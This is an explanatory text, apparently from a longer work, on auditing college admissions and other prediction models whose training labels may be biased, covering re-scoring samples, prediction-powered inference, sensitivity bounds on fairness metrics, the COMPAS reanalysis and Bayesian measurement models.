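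Agreement between two labels is more convincing when they are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Officers' scores and anonymously marked exams would be a better pair than two grade averages from the same courses. If two labels disagree, either at least one is a poor measure of what the college wants to know, or they measure different things.

Isley and colleagues repeated their admissions experiment with first-year quantitative grades as the label, which they consider much less likely to be biased than officers' scores. They used students who enrolled in 2024, added bias by raising men's grades and lowering women's by an average of up to one grade point, and selected the 20% with the highest predicted grades. The rubric models chose students with better original grades than the embedding models did, and the gender balance of their classes changed much less as the added bias grew.

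This supports the earlier results on class quality and gender balance. It doesn't test the result on audit bias, because the researchers hadn't made the male and female versions of these students' files needed for a correspondence audit. The repetition also used enrolled students from another year instead of a full applicant pool, so the label wasn't the only difference.

To isolate the effect of the label, an auditor has to keep the applicants the same. Friedman and colleagues found that test scores predicted academic outcomes four times as strongly as high-school grades did at highly selective private colleges in the United States. Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, found that high-school grades were four to six times more predictive of graduation within six years than SAT scores were, also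 among American undergraduates. Either the outcome or the type of college could explain the reversal.

### Who gets selected under other reasonable labels

In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) changed the label but kept the patients the same. They used the synthetic patient data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train models that predicted total health costs, avoidable costs, and the number of active chronic illnesses. They then selected the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each model.

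The choice of label made little difference to most of the outcomes measured. For example, the selected patients' share of all health costs varied by less than five percentage points between models. But the share of selected patients who were Black varied by more than ten points.

A college may also want to combine several labels, such as grades and leadership ratings. Watson-Daniels and colleagues averaged the three models' predictions and let the weights vary:

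combined score = w₁ × predicted total costs + w₂ × predicted avoidable costs + w₃ × predicted illnesses

The predictions are put on a common scale and combined using weights that add up to 1. An optimisation program can then find the weights that give a group its largest or smallest share of the places. In the patient data, the Black share was largest with 95% of the weight on illnesses and 5% on total costs. The combined score still identified patients with high values of each outcome it used reasonably well.

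Changing the weights could reverse the decision for nearly 5% of cases. When the researchers kept a single label and allowed models that were only slightly less accurate, the figure was between about 1% and 2%. But if the program had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected would get a place under any weights. A college could do the same calculation to find which applicants it would admit under every label it considers reasonable.

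The freedom to choose among labels also lets an auditor pick one that gives the answer they want. It would be safer to list the acceptable labels before seeing any results, then report the largest and smallest gaps across them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues looked at selection rates because error rates are hard to interpret when the correct label is in doubt. A model might have a high false positive rate under one label and a low one under another, with no obvious way to weigh the two.

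### Adding a known bias

In the admissions experiment, Isley and colleagues injected bias to learn how a model picks it up. An auditor can use the same method to find out whether an audit would notice a label error that worries them:

1. Choose an error that officers could plausibly have made, such as underrating women by half a point.
2. Add it to the labels and retrain the model.
3. Audit the new model with the altered labels, as someone unaware of the error would.
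4. Audit it again with the unaltered labels, to measure the harm that the added error did.
5. Repeat with larger errors and other kinds of error.

If the gap in step 4 grows while the gap in step 3 barely changes, the audit can't detect that kind of error. This happened in the face-outlining experiment by Parikh and colleagues.

A correspondence audit doesn't use labels to measure bias, so steps 3 and 4 give the same result. In the data from Isley and colleagues, the bias measured by the audit started at −0.64 ± 0.56 and rose by about 0.91 points for every point by which the labels favoured men. If the ±0.56 margin stays the same as label bias is added, the measured bias is clearly above zero only once the labels favour men by about 1.3 points (if the margin is two standard errors) or 1.9 points (if it is one). An audit with this much uncertainty could miss a label bias that changes many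 admissions decisions.

The auditor should also test the audit on errors it wasn't designed to find. Isley and colleagues tested the labels that rewarded certain majors, and the correspondence audit missed this error in the rubric models.

An auditor can also inject bias into the labels to test whether a conclusion depends on their being accurate. Suppose an audit finds that a model admits qualified men at a higher rate than qualified women, and the college suspects that its officers underrated women by half a point. The auditor can add half a point to the women's scores, retrain the model and repeat the audit. If the gap disappears, the finding depends on whether the college's suspicion is right.

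The main burden is computing time. Isley and colleagues ran their main regression models in roughly 12 hours on a four-core processor, but they estimate that their random forests took 2,000 to 3,000 processor-hours. A correspondence audit also needs altered versions of the files, which the researchers had for gender but not for race.

The test covers only the errors the auditor thinks of, and it can't show whether the officers made any of them. The original labels may already be biased, in which case adding half a point of bias brings the total to above or below half a point.

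### Re-scoring a random sample

To measure the error in its real labels, a college can have readers score some of the applications again. The sample should come at random from everyone who applied, including rejected applicants. The new readers should have more time and clearer instructions than the original officers, and they shouldn't see the old scores. The error for each applicant is the old score minus the new one, and the correction is:

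corrected gap = proxy gap − (men's average error − women's average error)

Suppose officers' scores are on average 1.0 point higher for men than for women in the full pool. The college re-scores 100 men and 100 women. The old scores turn out to be 0.4 points too high for men and 0.1 points too low for women, so the average errors are +0.4 and −0.1:

corrected gap = 1.0 − (0.4 − (−0.1)) = 0.5

Half of the apparent gap came from errors in the old scores. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each group, the uncertainty is:

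standard error = √(1.5² ÷ 100 + 1.5² ÷ 100) ≈ 0.21

95% interval = 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.21, or about 0.1 to 0.9

The interval excludes the original gap of 1.0, so the old scores probably exaggerated it. But the corrected gap could be nearly zero or nearly 1.0.

This calculation ignores sampling error in the full pool. That is reasonable if the college is asking only about these applicants, because it has an old score for every one of them. If the college wants to generalise to future applicants, the interval should be somewhat wider.

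### Prediction-powered inference

The correction is a simple case of a method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method combines a large set of machine-learning predictions with a small set of trusted, or "gold-standard", labels. It uses the trusted labels to estimate how far the predictions distort a result, then adjusts the result and its confidence interval. For a gap in averages, the same arithmetic is valid when officers' old scores replace the predictions.

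If the college ignored the old scores and compared only the 200 new ones, the 95% margin would be about 0.7 points instead of 0.4, assuming new scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points within each group. The old scores help because their errors vary less than the new scores do. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method remains valid even when the predictions are poor, although poor predictions do little to improve precision.

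Very poor old scores can make the simple correction less precise than ignoring them. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing a weight, λ, for the cheap labels. For a gap in averages, the estimate is:

corrected gap = new gap in the sample + λ × (old gap in the full pool − old gap in the sample)

Suppose the old scores show a gap of 1.1 in the sample and 1.0 in the full pool, while the new scores show a gap of 0.6 in the sample. With λ at 1, the estimated gap is 0.6 + (1.0 − 1.1), or 0.5, as before. With λ at 0, it is 0.6, which uses only the new scores. The method chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, and the estimate is essentially never less precise than it would be at either extreme.

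A college can also work out in advance how many files to re-score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of a given size, again ignoring sampling error in the full pool, it needs roughly:

files per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ gap)²

Detecting a gap of 0.5 points would take about 140 files per group if the old scores are used and their errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, or about 390 per group without the old scores. Reading the 280 files for both groups would take 280 hours if two people each spent half an hour on every file. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides more general formulas and software. It warns that researchers who treat predictions as gold-standard labels when planning a study will choose too small a sample.

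The new scores must also be separate from any data used to build the proxy. For example, to check the essay-quality score described earlier, a college would need officers' ratings of new essays. Reusing the 100 essays that set the score's weights would make the interval too narrow.

### Correcting error rates

A true positive rate is harder to correct than an average gap because the auditor needs to know which applicants were qualified. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, offer a method for this. Applied to admissions, it would have three steps:

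1. In the re-scored sample, fit a model for each group that estimates the probability that an applicant is qualified, using the admissions model's score, its decision and other available information.
2. Use these models to estimate the probability for every applicant who wasn't re-scored.
3. Divide the sum of the probabilities for those the admissions model would admit by the sum for everyone in the group.

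Suppose three women have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the admissions model admits the first two. The estimated true positive rate is (0.9 + 0.6) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5), or 75%. The same probabilities also give estimates of the false positive rate and the positive predictive value.

Gao and Gronsbell used the method to audit a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. In their data, 872 patients had trusted labels and another 28,766 had none. They found no statistically significant difference between white and non-white patients in true positive or false positive rates. The method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5% compared with using the 872 labels alone, so an auditor could get the same precision with 43.5% fewer labels.

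Their simulations also show the danger of filling in the missing labels with too rigid a model. In one scenario, an older method's 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 trusted labels and less than 40% with 1,000, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the wrong value. Gao and Gronsbell avoid this by always including the audited model's score and decision in step 1, so their estimates approach the truth as the sample grows, even if the probabilities aren't exactly right.

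The method requires a random sample, either from the whole pool or within each group. A college that re-scores only the applicants who appealed would need further corrections, because their old scores were probably less accurate than most. Small groups are also a problem. In a simulation with only 100 trusted labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals from this method and the others missed the true gap more often than they should have.

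### When the new readers share the old bias

All of these corrections assume that the new scores are correct on average. If the new readers also overrate men, the corrected gap will be too large by the amount of their bias. In the worked example, if the new scores favour men by 0.3 points, the true gap is 0.2 rather than 0.5. The interval of 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't account for this bias, and re-scoring 10,000 files would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

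Random mistakes by the new readers matter less for an average gap, because they tend to cancel out and only widen the uncertainty interval. They can still distort a true positive rate, because a small mistake can move an applicant across the line between qualified and unqualified.

Hiding names and pronouns may reduce bias that depends on knowing an applicant's gender. The college can test this by randomly assigning readers to score either the original files or redacted copies. If the gap between men and women is larger in the scores from the original files, gender signals are probably affecting the readers. But if recommenders wrote weaker letters for equally good women, both groups of readers will see the same weak letters. And if the scoring guide overvalues something men are more likely to have, such as an economics degree, readers who follow it carefully will repeat that error.

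## How much label error would overturn the finding?

A college may have no second label and no money to re-score old applications, or it may expect new readers to repeat the old mistakes. Its auditor can still do a sensitivity analysis. This means stating which label errors are possible, calculating the range of gaps they could produce, and looking for the amount of error that would change the audit's conclusion.

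### From a single figure to a range

In one version of the earlier two-group example, the officers had underrated 100 of group B's rejected applicants. The auditor doesn't know this and sees only these labels:

| Officers' label, group B | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Unqualified | 50 | 550 | 600 |

B's measured true positive rate is 300 of 400, or 75%, compared with 80% for A. Suppose the auditor takes A's labels as correct and assumes that the officers made only one kind of mistake in B, which was to label some qualified applicants unqualified. The auditor thinks they made at most 50 such mistakes among the 600. B's rate is then:

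true positive rate = (300 + underrated applicants admitted) ÷ (400 + all underrated applicants)

The rate is 350 of 450 (77.8%) if the model admitted all 50, and 300 of 450 (66.7%) if it rejected them all. The gap between the groups is therefore between 2.2 and 13.3 percentage points, and the labels provide no evidence favoring either end of that range.

The limit of 50 is the auditor's own judgment. Here it is too low, since the officers underrated 100 people and B's true rate of 60% is outside the range. With a limit of 100, the range would be 60% to 77.8%. An auditor who isn't sure of the limit should report the range for several limits.

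### The point at which the conclusion reverses

Raising the limit further cannot bring B's rate up to A's 80%. An underrated applicant raises the rate only if the model admitted them, and the model admitted only 50 of the people in B labelled unqualified. It would have had to admit at least 100 underrated applicants for the rate to reach 80% (400 of 500). So if the officers' only mistake was to underrate people in B, the auditor can be sure that the model admits B's qualified applicants at a lower rate than A's.

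Much less label error would overturn another conclusion from the same audit. Suppose the college's policy is to accept any gap of less than 10 points. The measured gap of 5 points passes. But if the labels underrated 29 of the B applicants whom the model rejected, under 3% of all B's applicants, correcting those labels would lower B's rate to 69.9% and push the gap over the limit.

The other rates also vary in how easily errors of this kind could overturn a finding:

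| Rate | A | B, measured | B, with up to 50 underrated | Underrated applicants needed to erase the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 75% | 66.7% to 77.8% | No number is enough |
| False positive rate | 10% | 8.3% | 0% to 9.1% | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 88.9% | 85.7% | 85.7% to 100% | 12 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 35% | 35% | No number is enough |

A dozen labeling errors among admitted applicants would be enough to reverse the finding on positive predictive value, because the measured gap is only about three points and the rate covers 350 people.

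### Errors in both directions and in both groups

The officers may also have overrated some applicants, in which case B's true positive rate could reach 80%. Suppose 25 of the 100 rejected applicants labelled qualified were unqualified. The model was right to reject them, so B's rate is 300 of 375, or 80%. With up to 50 errors in either direction, B's rate could be anywhere from 66.7% to 85.7%, so the gap could be as large as 13.3 points in A's favour or 5.7 in B's.

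Errors in A's labels could also overturn the finding. If the officers had underrated 34 of the applicants whom the model rejected from A, and every label in B were correct, A's true positive rate would be 400 of 534, or 74.9%, slightly below B's 75%. A college worried about prejudice against B may not think to look for underrated applicants in A, but officers in a hurry could easily miss 34 good candidates out of 1,000.

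### The general bounds

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived general formulas for the first kind of error. Four letters stand for shares of a group's applicants:

- a: labelled qualified and admitted
- b: labelled qualified and rejected
- c: labelled unqualified and admitted
- d: labelled unqualified and rejected

If α is the share whom the officers underrated, and α is no larger than c or d, the bounds are:

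a ÷ (a + b + α) ≤ true positive rate ≤ (a + α) ÷ (a + b + α)

(c − α) ÷ (c + d − α) ≤ false positive rate ≤ c ÷ (c + d − α)

a ÷ (a + c) ≤ positive predictive value ≤ (a + α) ÷ (a + c)

For group B, the four shares are 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.55. Setting α to 0.05 gives the ranges in the table above. These ranges can't be any narrower without further assumptions, because some pattern of errors produces each end of each range.

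Fogliato and colleagues assume that errors occur in only one direction and that one group's labels are correct. They call both assumptions implausible in practice and make them mainly to simplify the mathematics. The second assumption is easy to drop for these rates, because each group's bounds depend only on that group's labels.

### The COMPAS debate

Fogliato and colleagues developed the method for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The proxy is rearrest, which misses people who reoffend without getting caught. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool of this kind that courts use, had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate (100% minus the true positive rate) for Black defendants than for white ones. Its errors therefore tended to overstate the risk from Black defendants and understate the risk from white ones.

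Critics of ProPublica replied that COMPAS was well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested. Many people took the gaps in error rates to be only a by-product of the groups' different rearrest rates.

In their reanalysis, Fogliato and colleagues took the labels for Black defendants as correct and supposed that the police had missed some white reoffenders. The measured rates for white defendants were 23% for false positives and 48% for false negatives. These two figures alone show that at least one of the racial gaps in error rates must be as large for reoffending as for rearrest, or larger:

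1. The false positive gap is smaller in truth only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the missed white reoffenders high-risk.
2. The false negative gap is smaller in truth only if COMPAS rated more than 52% of them high-risk.
3. Both can't be true of the same people.

The argument works however many reoffenders the police missed.

The researchers then supposed that white defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants. In that case, the police would have missed reoffenders amounting to 12% of all white defendants. For most ways of dividing these missed reoffenders between high and low risk, the gaps in error rates were larger than ProPublica had measured. This weakens the by-product interpretation, because the gaps can persist or grow when the groups reoffend equally often. It doesn't show that they do reoffend equally often.

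The finding that COMPAS was calibrated was fragile. COMPAS comfortably passed a standard statistical test of calibration, but it would have failed if the police had missed just 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10. This scenario puts every error at the score where the measured difference between the groups was already largest. But when Fogliato and colleagues limited the missed reoffenders at each score to 10% of those rearrested, just 30, with scores from 6 to 8, would still have been enough for COMPAS to fail the test.

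A finding of bias could be just as sensitive to label error. The researchers built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk from white offenders. That apparent bias could disappear if 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the white reoffenders in the data, had escaped arrest. A college that adjusted a model's scores to correct a similar gap could introduce bias if the gap came from label error.

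### Automating the bounds with a causal graph

An auditor who wants a different rate or a different kind of error would need new formulas. Fawkes and colleagues built software that calculates the bounds without them. For a college, the procedure would be:

1. Draw a causal graph, which shows what can affect what. Arrows might run to the officers' label from the applicant's true quality, group and file.
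2. Choose a limit, δ, on the share of labels that are wrong.
3. Add any other assumptions, such as that officers never overrate anyone.
4. Have the program find the smallest and largest gaps that are consistent with the graph, the data and the assumptions.
5. Repeat with larger values of δ until the range includes a gap that would change the conclusion.

The program can cover every possible causal model because all the variables are categorical. For example, if a label is either "qualified" or "unqualified", it can depend on true quality in only four ways: it always matches, is always the opposite, is always "qualified", or is always "unqualified". A causal model is then a list of probabilities for such patterns, and the program searches for the list that gives the most extreme gap. If it stops before finding the exact answer, the range it reports is still valid but wider than necessary.

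The auditor needs each applicant's group, label and predicted outcome but not the application itself, which helps outsiders whom the college won't let read applications. Fawkes and colleagues checked the software on COMPAS, where its bounds matched the earlier formulas at every point they tested. They then reversed the direction of the errors, so that the labels included false convictions but no missed reoffenders, and got very different bounds.

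*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates bounds for measures of counterfactual fairness, which concern whether a person would have been treated differently as a member of another group. These measures can be uncertain even when every label is correct, because nobody observes the same person in both groups.

### Fourteen datasets

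Fawkes and colleagues ran their software on 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. On each dataset they trained 18 models, one for each combination of three model types and six fairness requirements, and calculated how unfair each model could really be if some of the data were wrong.

Gaps in true and false positive rates were more fragile than gaps in selection rates, but less fragile than measures similar to positive predictive value. Equalized odds, which takes the larger of the true and false positive rate gaps, was more fragile than either gap alone. Fawkes and colleagues found that small amounts of error could make the original result almost meaningless for every measure except selection rates.

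The ranking of measures by fragility varied between datasets. Positive predictive value was clearly the most fragile in the COMPAS data and several others. In the law school data and two sets of student grades, which Fawkes and colleagues classify as admissions data, the most fragile measures tended to be the true positive rate and the negative predictive value (among applicants the model rejects, the share who are unqualified). A college's true positive rates are therefore not necessarily less fragile than its predictive values.

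The researchers also combined two problems in US census data on income, allowing up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. A model trained to satisfy equalized odds could then have had the largest possible gap, with a rate of 100% in one group and 0% in the other.

Such small percentages can change the result so much because they are shares of the whole population, and in the worst case every error falls where it matters most. In the college example, 5% of the 2,000 applicants is 100 people. The model rejected 100 applicants from B whom the officers had labelled qualified. If those 100 labels were the wrong ones, B's true positive rate would be 100% instead of 75%.

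The combined range for the two problems was roughly the sum of their separate ranges for true and false positive rates, but smaller than the sum for predictive values.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Worst-case bounds can be too wide to be much use to an auditor. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. If the police had missed reoffenders who made up 12% of white defendants, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. Fogliato and colleagues accept that their worst cases are probably too pessimistic, because these assume that all the missed reoffenders had scores at one end of the range. In their simulations, missed reoffenders were usually spread across high and low scores. But the data alone generally can't rule out the extremes.

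The range for B's true positive rate is wide, but it was enough to show that the rate was below 80%. The auditor can also get a more precise answer by comparing two models. Suppose a second model admits everyone from B whom the first admits, plus 20 of the rejected applicants labelled qualified. With up to 50 underrated applicants, the first model's true positive rate is between 66.7% and 77.8%, and the second's is between 71.1% and 82.2%. The ranges overlap, but the second model's rate is between 4.4 and 5 percentage points higher, whoever the underrated applicants are. Liu and colleagues treat missing outcomes in the same way, always judging an algorithm and its alternatives under the same assumption about the missing labels.

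Evidence about the errors is the best way to narrow a range. A college that has re-scored even a small random sample can use the results to set the limit on the number of underrated applicants. *Econometric Inference with Machine-Learned Proxies* (2026) develops this approach for labels produced by a machine-learning model. In one of its examples, a program that identifies job advertisements offering remote work mislabelled 2% of the advertisements that people had also labelled. The method uses that error rate to set the bounds without assuming that the errors are random. For outcomes that exist only for selected people, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends reporting bounds under restrictions based on knowledge of the field.

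Assumptions can narrow a range just as effectively, even when they are false. Suppose the auditor removes the arrow from the applicant's file to the officers' label, which amounts to assuming that the officers underrated B's qualified applicants at random. Random mistakes don't change the true positive rate, as the earlier example showed, so the range shrinks to a single number, 75%, which is 15 points too high.

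Fawkes and colleagues found the same effect in the COMPAS data and warn that unrealistic assumptions can create "a false sense of security". They recommend that analysts always start with as few assumptions as possible, then add the others to see which ones produce the result.

Estimating the error rate from the proxy labels requires strong assumptions too. Fogliato and colleagues tried two established methods on the COMPAS data. By one method, police had missed 12% to 18% of white reoffenders, depending on the type of model. By the other, they had missed 54% or 55%. The researchers attribute this to assumptions that are unlikely to hold and models that predicted poorly.

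An auditor who can't defend any limit on the errors can still test a more modest claim, that the model predicts acceptable outcomes, such as grades or employment after graduation, better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as gender. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a test for this. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race. The test can miss a real difference, so a model that doesn't pass may still be sound. A model could also pass while underrating women, as long as its scores predict grades better than they predict gender.

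### Using what is known about the errors

Bounds don't distinguish likely patterns of error from far-fetched ones. If the auditor knows something about how the errors arose, a Bayesian measurement model can use that knowledge. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard explain how in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. The model includes the true label as an unknown. One set of equations describes how the true label depends on the applicant's file, and another describes how the proxy depends on the true label. The auditor expresses what they know about each unknown as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value, and the software combines the priors with the data.

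A simplified version for group B has two unknowns: how many applicants the officers underrated, and what share of those the model admitted. These are B's true positive rates for nine combinations:

| Applicants underrated | Model admitted none of them | Model admitted 25% | Model admitted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71.4% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| 60 | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

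If the auditor considers all nine combinations equally likely, B's expected rate is 68.7%, which is 11.3 points below A's. The chance that the gap is more than 10 points is four in nine. A college may find that more useful than a range from 60% to 77.8%, but the four-in-nine chance comes entirely from the auditor's prior. All nine combinations fit the officers' labels equally well, so the data can't make any of them more or less likely, and an auditor with a different prior would get a different answer.

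### Diabetes and health insurance

The method works well when the prior comes from good outside evidence. Mikhaeil and colleagues used an American health survey to predict who has diabetes. They used whether a person had ever been diagnosed as the proxy, and checked the predictions against the survey's blood tests. Earlier research had found that 29% of uninsured diabetics were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured ones.

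Mikhaeil and colleagues assumed that everyone has an underlying severity of diabetes. People have the disease if their severity is above zero, but they are diagnosed only if it is above a higher threshold, which depends on whether they are insured. About 14% of people have diabetes, so if 16% of insured diabetics are undiagnosed, roughly 12% of insured people should have a diagnosis. The figure for uninsured people is about 10%. The researchers set the insured and uninsured thresholds to match these proportions.

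Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk. Including insurance as a feature made this worse for uninsured people, because the models learned that they get fewer diagnoses. The main benefit of the measurement model was that its predictions closely matched the true rates in both groups. It was only slightly more accurate, classifying 86.2% of people correctly, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary models and 86.1% for a model trained on the true labels.

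A college could use the same structure. Officers would call an applicant qualified only if the applicant's quality was above a threshold, which could be higher for one group. But the college would need to know how often its officers miss qualified applicants in each group. Medical researchers could measure the equivalent rate with a blood test, but colleges have no comparable test for whether someone is a good student.

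### What happens when the prior is wrong

Mikhaeil and colleagues also applied a measurement model to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simulated example of arrests and neighbourhoods. The measurement model predicted criminal behaviour better than regressions trained on arrests, whether or not they included neighbourhood as a feature, and nearly as well as a model trained on the true behaviour. This is an optimistic test, because Mikhaeil and colleagues knew how the simulation worked and centred their most important priors on the correct values.

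They then tried wrong values for the two quantities that the data couldn't determine: how strongly behaviour affects arrests, and how behaviour differs between neighbourhoods. Errors in either made the predictions less accurate. The second had to be right to avoid predictions that were systematically too high or too low in some neighbourhoods.

In admissions, the second quantity corresponds to the real difference between groups. As with the two companies in the Amazon discussion, the auditor can't separate that difference from bias using the college's records, and so has to make an assumption about what the audit is meant to find out.

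To find out which priors matter, the auditor can change each one and see whether the results change. If they do, the auditor needs either strong evidence for that prior or a sensitivity analysis that reports the results across a range of values. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to such analyses in causal inference, notes that a prior can also assign all its probability to there being no classification errors. An auditor who treats the officers' labels as correct makes the same assumption without stating it.

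Some researchers know too little to choose a prior. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) considers a study with possible errors in the outcome and 18 other variables. A Bayesian model would have had to describe how all these errors were related, which the researchers knew very little about. For studies with no accurate data to check against, they suggest repeating the analysis under different assumptions about the errors, but note that nobody has yet published a detailed framework for doing this with 20 or more unreliable variables.

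### Letting more measurements supply the missing information

Newer methods try to learn about the errors from additional measurements. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, treat a patient's test results over time as signs of a disease that progresses through hidden stages. In simulations, an underdiagnosed group had 1.34 times as many cases as an ordinary model predicted. The new method reduced this ratio to 1.02. When the researchers violated the method's assumptions, its estimates of the disease process became less accurate, but its predictions were still better calibrated than the ordinary model's.

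*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) uses extra proxies that the bias doesn't affect. Both the biased label and the extra proxies depend on the true outcome, so comparing them can reveal how much of the label is bias. A college might compare its admissions officers' scores with anonymously marked exams, but this would work only if the exams were free of every bias that matters, including the effects of unequal tutoring.
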